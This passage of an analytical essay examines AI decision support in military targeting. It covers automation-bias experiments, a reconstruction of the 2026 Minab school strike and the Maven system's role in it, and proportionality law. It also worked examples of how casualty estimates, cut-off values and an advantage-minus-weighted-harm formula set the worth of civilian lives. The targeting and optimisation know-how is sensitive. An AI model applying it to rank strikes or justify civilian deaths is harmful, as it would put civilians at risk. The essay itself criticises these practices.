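Officers who distrust a system because they can't see how it reached its result may trust it more if they are shown. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the difference in how officers responded to AI and human intelligence. The second experiment, according to the blog reader, added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. According to the abstract, such "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

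Reducing aversion to machine advice is an improvement only if the advice deserves more trust than it gets, and a rise in approvals alone cannot show whether it does. Suppose officers approve 70% of correct nominations and 30% of wrong ones when they get no explanations, and designers then try two kinds of explanation.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations approved | 70% | 90% | 90% |
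| Wrong nominations approved | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Approvals per 1,000 nominations, if 100 are wrong | 660 | 820 | 860 |
| Wrong approvals among them | 30 | 10 | 50 |

Both explanations make officers more willing to accept the system's nominations. Explanation A also helps them spot mistakes, and wrong approvals fall by two-thirds. Explanation B only makes every nomination more convincing, so wrong approvals rise. An army that measured acceptance alone would prefer B. The Israeli result could fit either pattern unless the researchers also checked whether participants rejected more of the wrong recommendations. Participants did evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which is a hopeful sign, but people can think hard about selected evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

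The phone repairer's case shows how this could happen. The source data might show that he changed phones, called known fighters and was in a building that fighters use. All three could be true and make an officer more certain, even though his repair shop explains them. To notice the mistake, the officer would also need to see the evidence against a high score.

Another reader of Schneier's blog, who says he used to work with such analysts, asks how anyone can tell whether they are seeing all of the evidence. He writes that in his day people handled information at every step, and staff could trace an item back through them to check its reliability. That is harder when software has already selected and merged the reports.

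Wider research on explanations has produced mixed results. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A short list of reasons next to a score is easy to build and quick to read, but it may well increase misplaced trust.

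The West Point procedure, in which participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, suggests a simple alternative. An officer could read the underlying records and write down whether the man is a fighter, and why, before seeing the man's score. The officer and a supervisor could then see any disagreement with the system. This would take longer than reading a score and a summary, and it would not supply evidence missing from the file. But it would keep the officer's judgment separate from the system's, and the army would soon have a record of how often the two disagree.

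### From the laboratory to a headquarters

None of these experiments put anyone's life at stake, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. People who know that a mistake will kill someone may check the advice more carefully, but fear of guilt can also make them want to share the decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which someone defers to a system partly because others, including whoever chose to introduce it, then seem to share the blame. A cadet who misidentifies a drawing of an aircraft has no guilt to avoid, so this kind of experiment will not reveal that motive.

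The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20. Participants who have just read the instructions are probably more alert than an officer in the third week of a campaign who has slept badly and seen hundreds of similar files.

Officers also get used to a system that is usually right. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The advice at West Point was wrong about half the time, so the cadets had little chance to grow comfortable with it. An officer whose last fifty checks all confirmed the software has learned that checking is usually unnecessary. The cadets' error rate of one in twelve may therefore underestimate that officer's, even before any long-term loss of skill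 is considered.

The cadets also looked at the aircraft before receiving advice, whereas a targeting officer usually opens a file because software has already nominated the person in it, and he reads every later item with that in mind. The West Point measure also excludes people who were wrong at first and became more confident when the system agreed with them. In a headquarters, such agreement could stop an officer from looking further.

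The most important thing the experiments omit is pressure from superiors, because it can change which choice feels safe. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act. For a participant alone at a computer, refusing a strike is the cautious choice, which could explain part of the aversion in the Israeli study. In B.'s unit, where superiors were shouting for more targets, an officer would have had to justify repeated refusals but not approvals. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They probably did, but officers at war are watched too, by commanders who may want something different from them.

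The Israeli experiment and the reports about Lavender are therefore compatible. The same soldier could hesitate over an AI recommendation when the choice is entirely his and approve it in seconds when the army has told him to treat it much like an order. Kahn and colleagues accept that military procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would not call the result automation bias, because the fault lies with senior decisions and not with the individual operator. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it means an army could train every officer as well as the best West Point cadet and still have people who approve whatever the system nominates.

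They propose experiments with teams, and with sergeants, officers from other services and people in the middle of their careers. An even better test would give a whole targeting cell a system that is right nine times out of ten, keep the cell working for several weeks, and have a general ask every evening how many targets it had approved. Armed forces already hold exercises in which such cells practise with the real software, so the main additional requirement would be a willingness to plant mistakes and publish how many got through.

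## The Minab school strike, traced through the targeting process

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake behind the strike passed through a headquarters that used the Maven Smart System, and nobody stopped it. The case is useful evidence because researchers would otherwise have to plant a mistake to learn whether a targeting cell catches it.

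The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times carried in September. Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described an accumulation of small failures and said they could not share everything they knew. The Pentagon had not released its findings, so outsiders could not check the officials' account against them.

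### A military building that became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also operated openly. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

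A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but entered it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff rely on. That database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school. Newer images would have solved the first problem, but the second needed someone to look more carefully.

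### From the database to the first-day list

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which left planners less time to settle the list of targets. The IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, still under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The recommendation would have been reasonable if the site had still been an IRGC facility, so the error was hard to see from the list alone.

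In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists and assess how well the targets fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. That figure does not cover the whole process, since analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review targets too. It also does not show how long any of them spent on the Minab file.

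According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this, but one possible reason is that Maven brings together more than 150 data inputs, and people who see so many sources on one screen may assume that the software has compared them.

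Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. So the software may have done everything Palantir promised while staff skipped a check that they thought it was doing. Palantir had people inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, and staff could presumably have asked them what it checked.

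### Warnings that commanders reportedly disregarded

According to a July CNN report summarised by SAN, the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as the military rushed to build its lists, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts had been unable to update all the information in time, and one of CNN's sources said "it was obviously old info".

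According to Bloomberg, staff relied on the software to warn them about stale data, while according to CNN, the warnings existed and commanders went ahead regardless. Both accounts could be true of different people. A senior commander could have accepted the risk of using old records in general, while a more junior officer saw no warning beside this particular target and assumed that someone had checked it. It would help to know how many records carried a warning, because disregarding the warnings is much harder to excuse if there were only a few. Warnings on most records would have given commanders little reason to single out Minab.

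### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon used to have far more people whose job was to look for civilians near a target. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams for this work. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

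Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from about 200 people to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though SAN reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts. In May 2026 an inspector general's review concluded that the US military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws that require it to maintain a working policy on civilian casualties and a centre of expertise on protecting civilians.

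No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because someone had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but they were speaking generally. Bloomberg found it unclear whether the usual checks would have raised questions about this site. They probably would have, because anyone mapping civilian life around the base would have needed recent images or local listings, and either could have revealed the school.

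The old team would also have had time to check the targets. Checking the first day's 1,000 or so at half an hour each would take about 500 hours, or a little over six working days for ten people and more than twelve weeks for one.

### The strike and the death toll

A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up to investigate abuses in Iran concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building they hit. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the IRGC compound next door. The mistake was in the choice of target, so greater accuracy would not have helped.

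Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave an early figure of at least 175. Minab's prosecutor later counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and seven parents. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports both the prosecutor's count and one by independent investigators, who found 157 dead, 123 of them children. In March, an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) objected that every figure came from the Iranian government. The objection was fair at the time, but the later counts agree closely and are lower than the government's first ones.

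### The inquiries and the American response

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had pointed to a targeting mistake, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report that an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause. Hegseth announced a formal investigation two days later and promised to share the truth "when we have it". In July President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

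Admiral Cooper, who heads Centcom and ordered the investigation, told Congress in May that the school stood on the grounds of an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Even if the base was active, the school had been behind its own wall for about nine years, and being next to a military base does not make a school a lawful target.

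The UN mission's report, published in September, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said US forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

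Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a news item on Antiwar.com, summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. US forces aimed at the building, but the finding of recklessness does not mean they knew it was a school. The evidence for recklessness depends heavily on what each person knew. If commanders saw a warning on this record and approved the strike anyway, they knowingly took a risk. Staff who saw no warning and trusted the software were careless, but it is less clear that they knew of the danger.

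The reported tip about a commander also makes it less certain that a stale database entry explains the strike. Both explanations could be true if recent intelligence placed him somewhere in the compound and the old record showed the school as one of its buildings. But if the tip was about the school building itself, the error did not come only from the database.

The White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as reported, explained how the school got onto the target list. The UN report is not legally binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

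The Pentagon's findings should be more informative about the software. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, relays a later Bloomberg report in *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed* that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the US midterm elections in November. The Pentagon also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

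Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Iranian state media, reported on 22 November that Iran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. An Iranian vice-president said that some of the lawsuits were still being registered. If any of them goes ahead, a court might obtain documents that the Pentagon has not published, though governments can usually resist such requests by citing secrecy.

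### Which causes depended on the software

Most of the reported causes could have existed in a headquarters without a decision-support system (DSS).

| Reported cause | Could it have existed without a DSS? |
|---|---|
| The main database still listed the site as military | Yes, and planners working by hand would have used the same entry |
| The 2019 note was in an unconnected system | Yes, and better-connected software might have brought it to light |
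| The government demanded an overwhelming first day | Yes, though staff might have prepared fewer targets |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Yes |
| Commanders disregarded warnings about old records | Yes, if staff had marked the records by hand |
| Staff prepared target lists in minutes | Probably not |
| Some staff expected software to catch stale data | No |

The outdated entry could have led to the strike by itself if nobody had questioned it. In a similar case in 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US databases still placed at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about that target too, but the attack went ahead. Semafor's sources blame people for Minab, and according to its article, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The IRGC compound was a fixed site that US intelligence had known about for years.

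The officials listed overreliance on AI as one failure among several, so NDTV's claim that it "was behind" the strike is misleading. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that Claude suggested the school or that a language model was involved in the old classification.

The strongest argument for blaming the software is that it removed chances to notice the mistake. Suppose four people in turn handle an outdated record, and each has a 50% chance of realising that something is wrong. The record gets past all four about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If software that cannot detect the problem replaces two of them, the record gets past the other two 25% of the time, which is four times as often.

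This calculation assumes the four people notice things independently. If they all read the same database entry and none looks at a new picture, four people may be little better than one. The hours staff used to spend on target lists would have protected the school only if someone had used some of that time to look beyond the database. The published accounts do not show how often staff did this before Maven, so it is hard to know how much protection the faster process removed.

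### A question that nobody asked again

The Minab strike differs from the reported use of Lavender, in which software scored people and officers adopted the result. No public account suggests that Maven calculated how likely the school was to be a military building. People had classified the site as military years earlier, probably correctly at the time, and the classification stayed in the database after it was no longer accurate. Maven then helped staff assess how well the site, still listed as an IRGC naval site, fitted the aims of the first day.

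The law required someone to ask what the building was as of February 2026. The classification made that question look settled, and a recommendation based on that classification gave staff even less reason to ask it again. Staff therefore seem to have answered an easier question instead. Those who expected Maven to flag old data also made an error of omission.

But if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders made the most consequential choice themselves. They knew that some of their information was old, but they wanted to move quickly and approved the strikes. Overriding a warning is an exercise of judgment, even if a poor one. Training staff to trust Maven less would not have changed that decision.

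The people describing these events also have reasons to emphasise different causes. Military officials may prefer to blame software or political appointees, and Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. The Pentagon could settle part of the dispute by publishing what was on screen when each person approved the Minab target, including any warning and the date of the latest image.

### The checks added after the strike

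After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. They also flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

This is a better use of the software than finding more targets, and it might have helped in Minab. A program could compare the date of a classification with later images, or search everything on file about a location for the word "school". But it can find a note like the analyst's only if it has access to the system where the note is stored. Finding "some anomalies" is also a weak measure of success unless we know how many the program missed.

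The new checks could make the original misunderstanding worse. Staff who wrongly believed that Maven looked for stale data now have good reason to believe it, and they may check the data less carefully themselves. Centcom would need to tell them which records the program compares and how often it fails. It would also need to decide what happens after a warning. If commanders in a hurry can dismiss a warning with a click, the program will not prevent the kind of decision that CNN described. The system could block the target until a named officer records why the old information is still correct.

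As a simpler safeguard, a person could look at a recent picture of each fixed target before anyone approved it and record the picture's date, which would not need new software. At five minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people. A five-minute check would not reveal every hidden clinic or converted office, but it could have identified the school in Minab by its soccer pitch and painted walls.

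## Whether civilian harm can be weighed by optimisation

If the building in Minab had still been a military one, the law would also have required staff to consider, before attacking it, how many civilians nearby would die and whether that was too many. Software can help estimate the number. But a program can't be used to determine whether the number is too high unless someone specifies how much military advantage a civilian life is worth, and the law gives no such figure.

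### What the proportionality rule prohibits

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack when the expected "incidental" harm (civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, taken together) "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that the rule is also customary law, so it binds states that have not ratified the Protocol, and that it applies in civil wars too.

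The rule applies only once the attacker has established that the target is lawful. Nobody may attack a working school with no military use, however few people are inside.

*The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about twenty military and legal experts, gives the main interpretations of the other terms. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, a "concrete and direct" advantage is substantial and fairly close in time. Britain's military manual rules out "some pious hope" that an attack will help in the long run. Destroying a bridge that enemy tanks need tomorrow is therefore a military advantage. Political gains, such as frightening a government into negotiations, do not count, and neither does damage to civilian morale.

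The Protocol does not define "excessive", and military manuals mostly give obvious examples. Burundi's manual calls it disproportionate to bombard a village because of a single sniper. Britain's manual accepts an attack on a munitions factory that kills only the civilians who work there.

Courts have done little to clarify how civilian harm should be weighed. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia condemned the shelling of a football tournament in Sarajevo, where an unknown number of off-duty soldiers stood in a crowd of about 200 that included many children. Germany's federal prosecutor, by contrast, concluded that an air strike on two fuel tankers and senior Taliban would not have been disproportionate even if the officer who ordered it had expected dozens of civilian casualties.

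For the cases in between, lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded. In the Sarajevo case, the tribunal asked whether a well-informed person in the attacker's position, using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends on the harm the attacker could have foreseen, even if the actual harm was much greater or smaller.

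Reasonable commanders can still disagree. One expert at the meeting imagined a strike that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and would also damage a school. The expert saw no clear answer. In a separate discussion, other experts said that armed forces had given them radically different answers to the same hypothetical case. Most of the experts thought the law could work while leaving commanders this latitude.

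The proportionality rule's vague wording was a compromise. Sari recounts in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that several states opposed the rule in the 1970s because it would in effect permit attacks that killed civilians. Others replied that armies would not obey a total ban. The states eventually accepted a limit on harm, provided attackers also had to take precautions.

### What software can estimate

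Militaries call the prediction of harm to civilians collateral damage estimation. A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction (2015) covers it, along with no-strike sites and human shields, and a United Nations compilation (2017) lists some of the standard terms. Staff choose a weapon and look up its collateral effects radius, the distance from the point of impact within which it can harm people. They then mark the area at risk, called the collateral hazard area, and estimate casualties by working out who is likely to be there at the planned hour.

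For an invented strike on a headquarters in a city, the last step might look like this:

| Place | Civilians expected | Chance that each dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target building | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| Building next door | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| Street | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Total | 38 | | 10 |

Software can repeat the calculation for a smaller bomb, another angle or a different hour, and may find a way to destroy the headquarters that kills fewer people. Few planners could compare several hundred variations before an attack.

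The count of people is the weakest part of the estimate. If 20 displaced relatives have moved into the target building without the army's knowledge, the expected deaths there rise from 6 to 21 and the total from 10 to 25. A senior Israeli military source told the Guardian that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building and showed the result as green, yellow or red. The source considered the measurement very accurate. But an officer who sees only green cannot tell whether it means that nobody remains or that a few people do, or when anyone last checked.

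Armed forces therefore need people who know how civilians live in the area. When Defense Secretary Hegseth proposed cutting the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, US Central Command warned in a memo that this would lead to more misidentified targets, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). He cut most of the staff anyway. Software can still produce a casualty estimate that looks just as precise without these specialists.

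The estimate also depends on whom the army counts as a civilian. If a system like Lavender wrongly identifies the phone repairer as a fighter, staff will count his death as an advantage instead of harm, so a single mistake distorts both sides of the comparison. Official totals depend on similar choices. The Pentagon acknowledged killing more than 150 civilians in 2025, but that figure left out everyone who died in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

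Military advantage is harder still to calculate. Destroying a bridge delays an enemy column only if it has no other crossing. The advantage of killing a commander, as the experts at the 2016 meeting pointed out, depends on what he would have done next and how easily someone could replace him. Some armed forces nevertheless use a matrix that rates both advantage and harm as low, medium or high, or with numbers. A strike with low advantage and high harm is immediately classed as excessive, while some other combinations go to a more senior officer. The figure for advantage is usually somebody's opinion, although it looks like the output of a casualty estimate.

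### The exchange rate between advantage and harm

Once both sides have numbers, a programmer can ask a computer to find the best strike. The simplest instruction is:

maximise A − λH

The program scores a strike as A − λH, where A is the military advantage in points, H is the expected number of civilian deaths, and λ (lambda) is how many points of advantage one civilian death cancels. If the score is below zero, the program recommends not attacking.

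Say the strike on the headquarters has an advantage of 8 and, as in the table above, 10 expected deaths. A second strike, on a supply truck, has an advantage of 3 and 2 expected deaths.

| λ | Strike 1: 8 − 10λ | Strike 2: 3 − 2λ | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | Strike 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.6 | Strike 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | Strike 2 |
| 2 | −12 | −1 | Neither |

The program switches from the headquarters to the truck when λ passes 0.625, and rejects both strikes once λ passes 1.5. The bombs, the buildings and the people in them are the same in every row, so the program's output changes only because someone put a different value on civilian lives.

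More battlefield data would not reveal the correct λ. According to Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, neither law nor doctrine contains a table in which a tank is worth two civilian casualties. A strike's score is negative when H is greater than A ÷ λ, so whoever chooses λ decides how much civilian harm counts as "excessive".

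A program could infer the rate λ from the strikes that commanders approved and refused. This would show which rate an army has been using, but not whether it was lawful. If the army had spent a year approving excessive strikes, the program would learn to recommend more of them. Court rulings could not correct the program, because there are only a handful and they concern very different attacks.

Fixing λ would not settle the matter either, because people still have to score the advantage. At λ = 1, the headquarters scores −2 and the truck scores 1. An officer who wants to attack the headquarters can raise its score to 2 by arguing that its advantage is really 12. Commanders who want consistent decisions would have to supervise the advantage scores as closely as λ.

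Because H counts only deaths, the formula also leaves out injuries and damage to civilian property, which the rule covers. Including them would require weighting each against deaths. The experts agreed that lives outweigh property, but disagreed about whether extremely serious damage could ever outweigh a single life. H is also an average, so it doesn't distinguish between one certain death and a 1% chance of killing 100 people. Both give H = 1, but a commander might have good reasons to treat them differently.

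### How a cap on total harm can admit an excessive strike

A commander who does not want to state how much military advantage would justify each civilian death might cap the expected deaths instead. For example, he could tell the program to find the set of strikes that offers the greatest total advantage with no more than 20 expected civilian deaths in total.

Staff might have ten possible strikes on isolated positions, each with an advantage of 3 and 0.5 expected civilian deaths, for a total of 30 points of advantage and 5 expected deaths. An eleventh strike would kill one lookout in an apartment block, with an advantage of 1 and 12 expected deaths. The program adds it because the total advantage rises to 31 and the first ten strikes have so few expected deaths that the new total, 17, is still under the cap. Taken alone, the strike on the lookout is excessive, and very close to bombarding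 a village because of one sniper.

By setting a cap, the commander still chose an exchange rate. As long as total deaths stay below 20, the program includes any strike that offers some advantage, however many deaths it adds, so the λ it applies is zero. Once the cap is reached, the program must drop some strikes to fit others, and it favours those with more advantage per death. The implied rate, which economists call a shadow price, then depends on which other targets are on the list.

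Totals from real campaigns can also hide how deadly individual strikes were. The US campaign in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians, and ProPublica reports that most of them died in two strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, so the campaign averaged about one civilian death for every seven targets. The two deadliest strikes averaged at least 38 civilian deaths each. Neither average is enough to judge whether those two strikes were unlawful, because that depends on the civilian harm commanders expected and the military advantage they stood to gain.

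The proportionality rule applies to each attack, but lawyers disagree about how much one attack can include. About ten states have declared that they assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". This makes sense for deception. In 1944 the Allies bombed targets around Calais mainly to convince Germany that they would land there and not in Normandy, and that advantage isn't visible if each bombed bridge is assessed alone. At least one author would count the advantage of the entire campaign. Others would count only the advantage of an operation with definite limits, and they have the better argument, because otherwise the advantage of the ten other strikes could be used to justify the strike on the lookout.

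Total civilian harm may matter as well as the harm from each strike. In the Kupreškić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that many attacks of doubtful legality could together break the law. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia replied that lawful attacks do not add up to a crime. A cap on total harm could provide some of the restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky want from stricter limits, provided that each strike also had to pass the proportionality test on its own.

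### Limits that commanders have already set

Armed forces were choosing such rates before anyone proposed to optimise them. The US military long used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed approval from someone more senior. BuzzFeed News, drawing on leaked documents, gives a value of 30 for Iraq just after the 2003 invasion. It was reportedly 6 there after 2010, and as low as 1 in Afghanistan. The campaign against Islamic State began with a value of 0. According to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), this allowed strikes only where there was no chance of killing civilians, such as on an isolated machine-gun post. By 2016 the value in Iraq had reportedly risen to 5.

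A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the value was only "a way of deciding who can approve the attack". A strike above the value could be lawful if the target was important enough, and a strike below it could be excessive. The academic Neta Crawford, in WBUR (2016), likewise describes a threshold above which the United States would hesitate to strike.

In practice, soldiers do not always seem to have kept this distinction. An intelligence official recalled asking drone operators how they decided that too many civilians were present. One soldier answered, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." The account is second-hand, but the mistake is easy to make, because a soldier who needs no permission to kill nine civilians may stop asking what their deaths would achieve.

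Approval limits apply only to the deaths that staff expect, so they do not protect people whom staff have failed to notice. In March 2015, when the limit was zero, a US strike on a checkpoint in Hatra, Iraq, probably killed four civilians, including a child. Coalitions can also get around the limits. Gisel reports that when one country's forces needed higher approval for a mission, an ally without such a procedure sometimes carried it out instead.

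According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018 and later discussed whether to restore it or find a non-numerical alternative. The Pentagon still had to decide who could approve a strike. Allam reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Letting lower-ranking officers approve the same strikes has much the same effect as raising the cut-off value.

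According to *+972*'s sources, the army set numerical limits on civilian deaths in Gaza by the target's rank. One officer said that the army allowed up to 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first week of the war, and at another point only 5. Another remembered a limit of 20. For Hamas's most senior figures the limit was reportedly over 100, and one source described separate calculations for a battalion commander and a brigade commander.

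If the army gave civilian lives the same weight in every strike, limits of 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and 100 for one of Hamas's top leaders imply that it valued one such leader as much as five junior militants. Yet the same investigation reported that the army used unguided bombs on junior militants because it did not want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. It is hard to see how a reasonable commander could consider a man too unimportant for a guided bomb but important enough to justify the deaths of 20 civilians.

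The change from 15 to 5 means that the army either tripled the weight it gave to a civilian life or decided that a junior militant was worth a third as much as before. The experts at the 2016 meeting accepted that military advantage varies with the course of a war, but nearly all of them thought that the weight of a civilian life stays constant.

The Israeli military denies that it worked this way. It said it assesses advantage and expected harm for each target rather than by category, does not attack when the harm would be excessive, and chooses munitions for both operational and humanitarian reasons. It could support this by publishing the orders in force in October 2023. A limit would not prove a crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that critics who called the American cut-off value a war crime ignored what the statute of the International Criminal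 Court requires about a commander's state of mind. The statute also covers only "clearly" excessive harm, a narrower category than the Protocol's.

### Whether numbers hide the choice or expose it

A score of 1.6 against 1 looks like a measurement on a screen, and an officer who sees it may not know that λ was 0.7 or that the order would have been reversed at 0.5. Writing for the Lieber Institute, the researcher Anna Greipl warns that legal reasoning may turn into a logic of optimisation and speed without users noticing. The law offers little direct protection against this. Lyngaas reports that it makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI, although experts say people should never hand over the weighing of civilian deaths.

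Limits also encourage people to treat them as allowances. If the limit is 15, a strike expected to kill 14 civilians is approved as easily as a strike expected to kill one, so staff have less reason to look for a smaller bomb. Enemy fighters adapt to such rules too. A former US official told BuzzFeed News that once fighters hear that American forces will not strike when civilians are present, they never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back.

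Commanders who avoid numbers still trade lives against military advantage. An officer might approve the strike on the headquarters and, a week later, refuse the one on the truck. The first decision makes sense only if λ is below 0.8 and the second only if it is above 1.5, so no single exchange rate justifies both. The officer may have been tired, or a colleague may have been on duty that week. Either way, whether the people near a target lived depended on something other than the law, and nobody would have noticed the inconsistency without numbers.

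Software could search an army's records for such pairs without anyone setting a value for λ. A pair might have a good explanation, for example that the truck was parked beside a clinic, but someone would have to give it. The check works only if staff score the advantage before they know the decision, since otherwise they can adjust the scores to fit. Some experts at the 2016 meeting also wanted states to publish their records of these decisions after a war, but others feared that future enemies would exploit the records.

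The legal scholar Luigi Daniele has proposed something close to a fixed rate. He argues that civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. An attack would therefore be indiscriminate, whatever its military advantage, if its planners expected it to affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives. This rule is clear, and it would have ruled out killing 15 civilians to reach one junior militant. But under it, a rifleman and an ammunition depot each count as one objective. Sari rejects the proposal as contrary to the law and to what states do, and would rather strengthen the duty to take precautions.

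Software can support that duty without knowing the exchange rate. Suppose that staff find three ways to attack the headquarters:

| Option | Advantage | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 8 | 10 |
| Small bomb by day | 8 | 6 |
| Small bomb at night, when fewer fighters are there | 7 | 2 |

The program can discard the large bomb, because it kills more civilians for no extra advantage and would score lower at any λ above zero. It cannot choose between the other two options in the same way, because the night attack scores higher only if λ is above 0.25. For these two, the screen should show separate figures and no combined score. A commander who prefers to attack by day would then have to write down why waiting for night was not feasible, and why one more point of advantage was worth four more expected deaths.

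## Whether a system without moral understanding can advise on force

A commander who has to justify in writing why one more point of advantage was worth four more deaths could ask a language model to draft the justification. Within seconds, it would produce a fluent paragraph citing the right article of the Protocol, and it would probably argue for the opposite conclusion just as fluently if asked. Neither paragraph would show that the model understands why the deaths matter.

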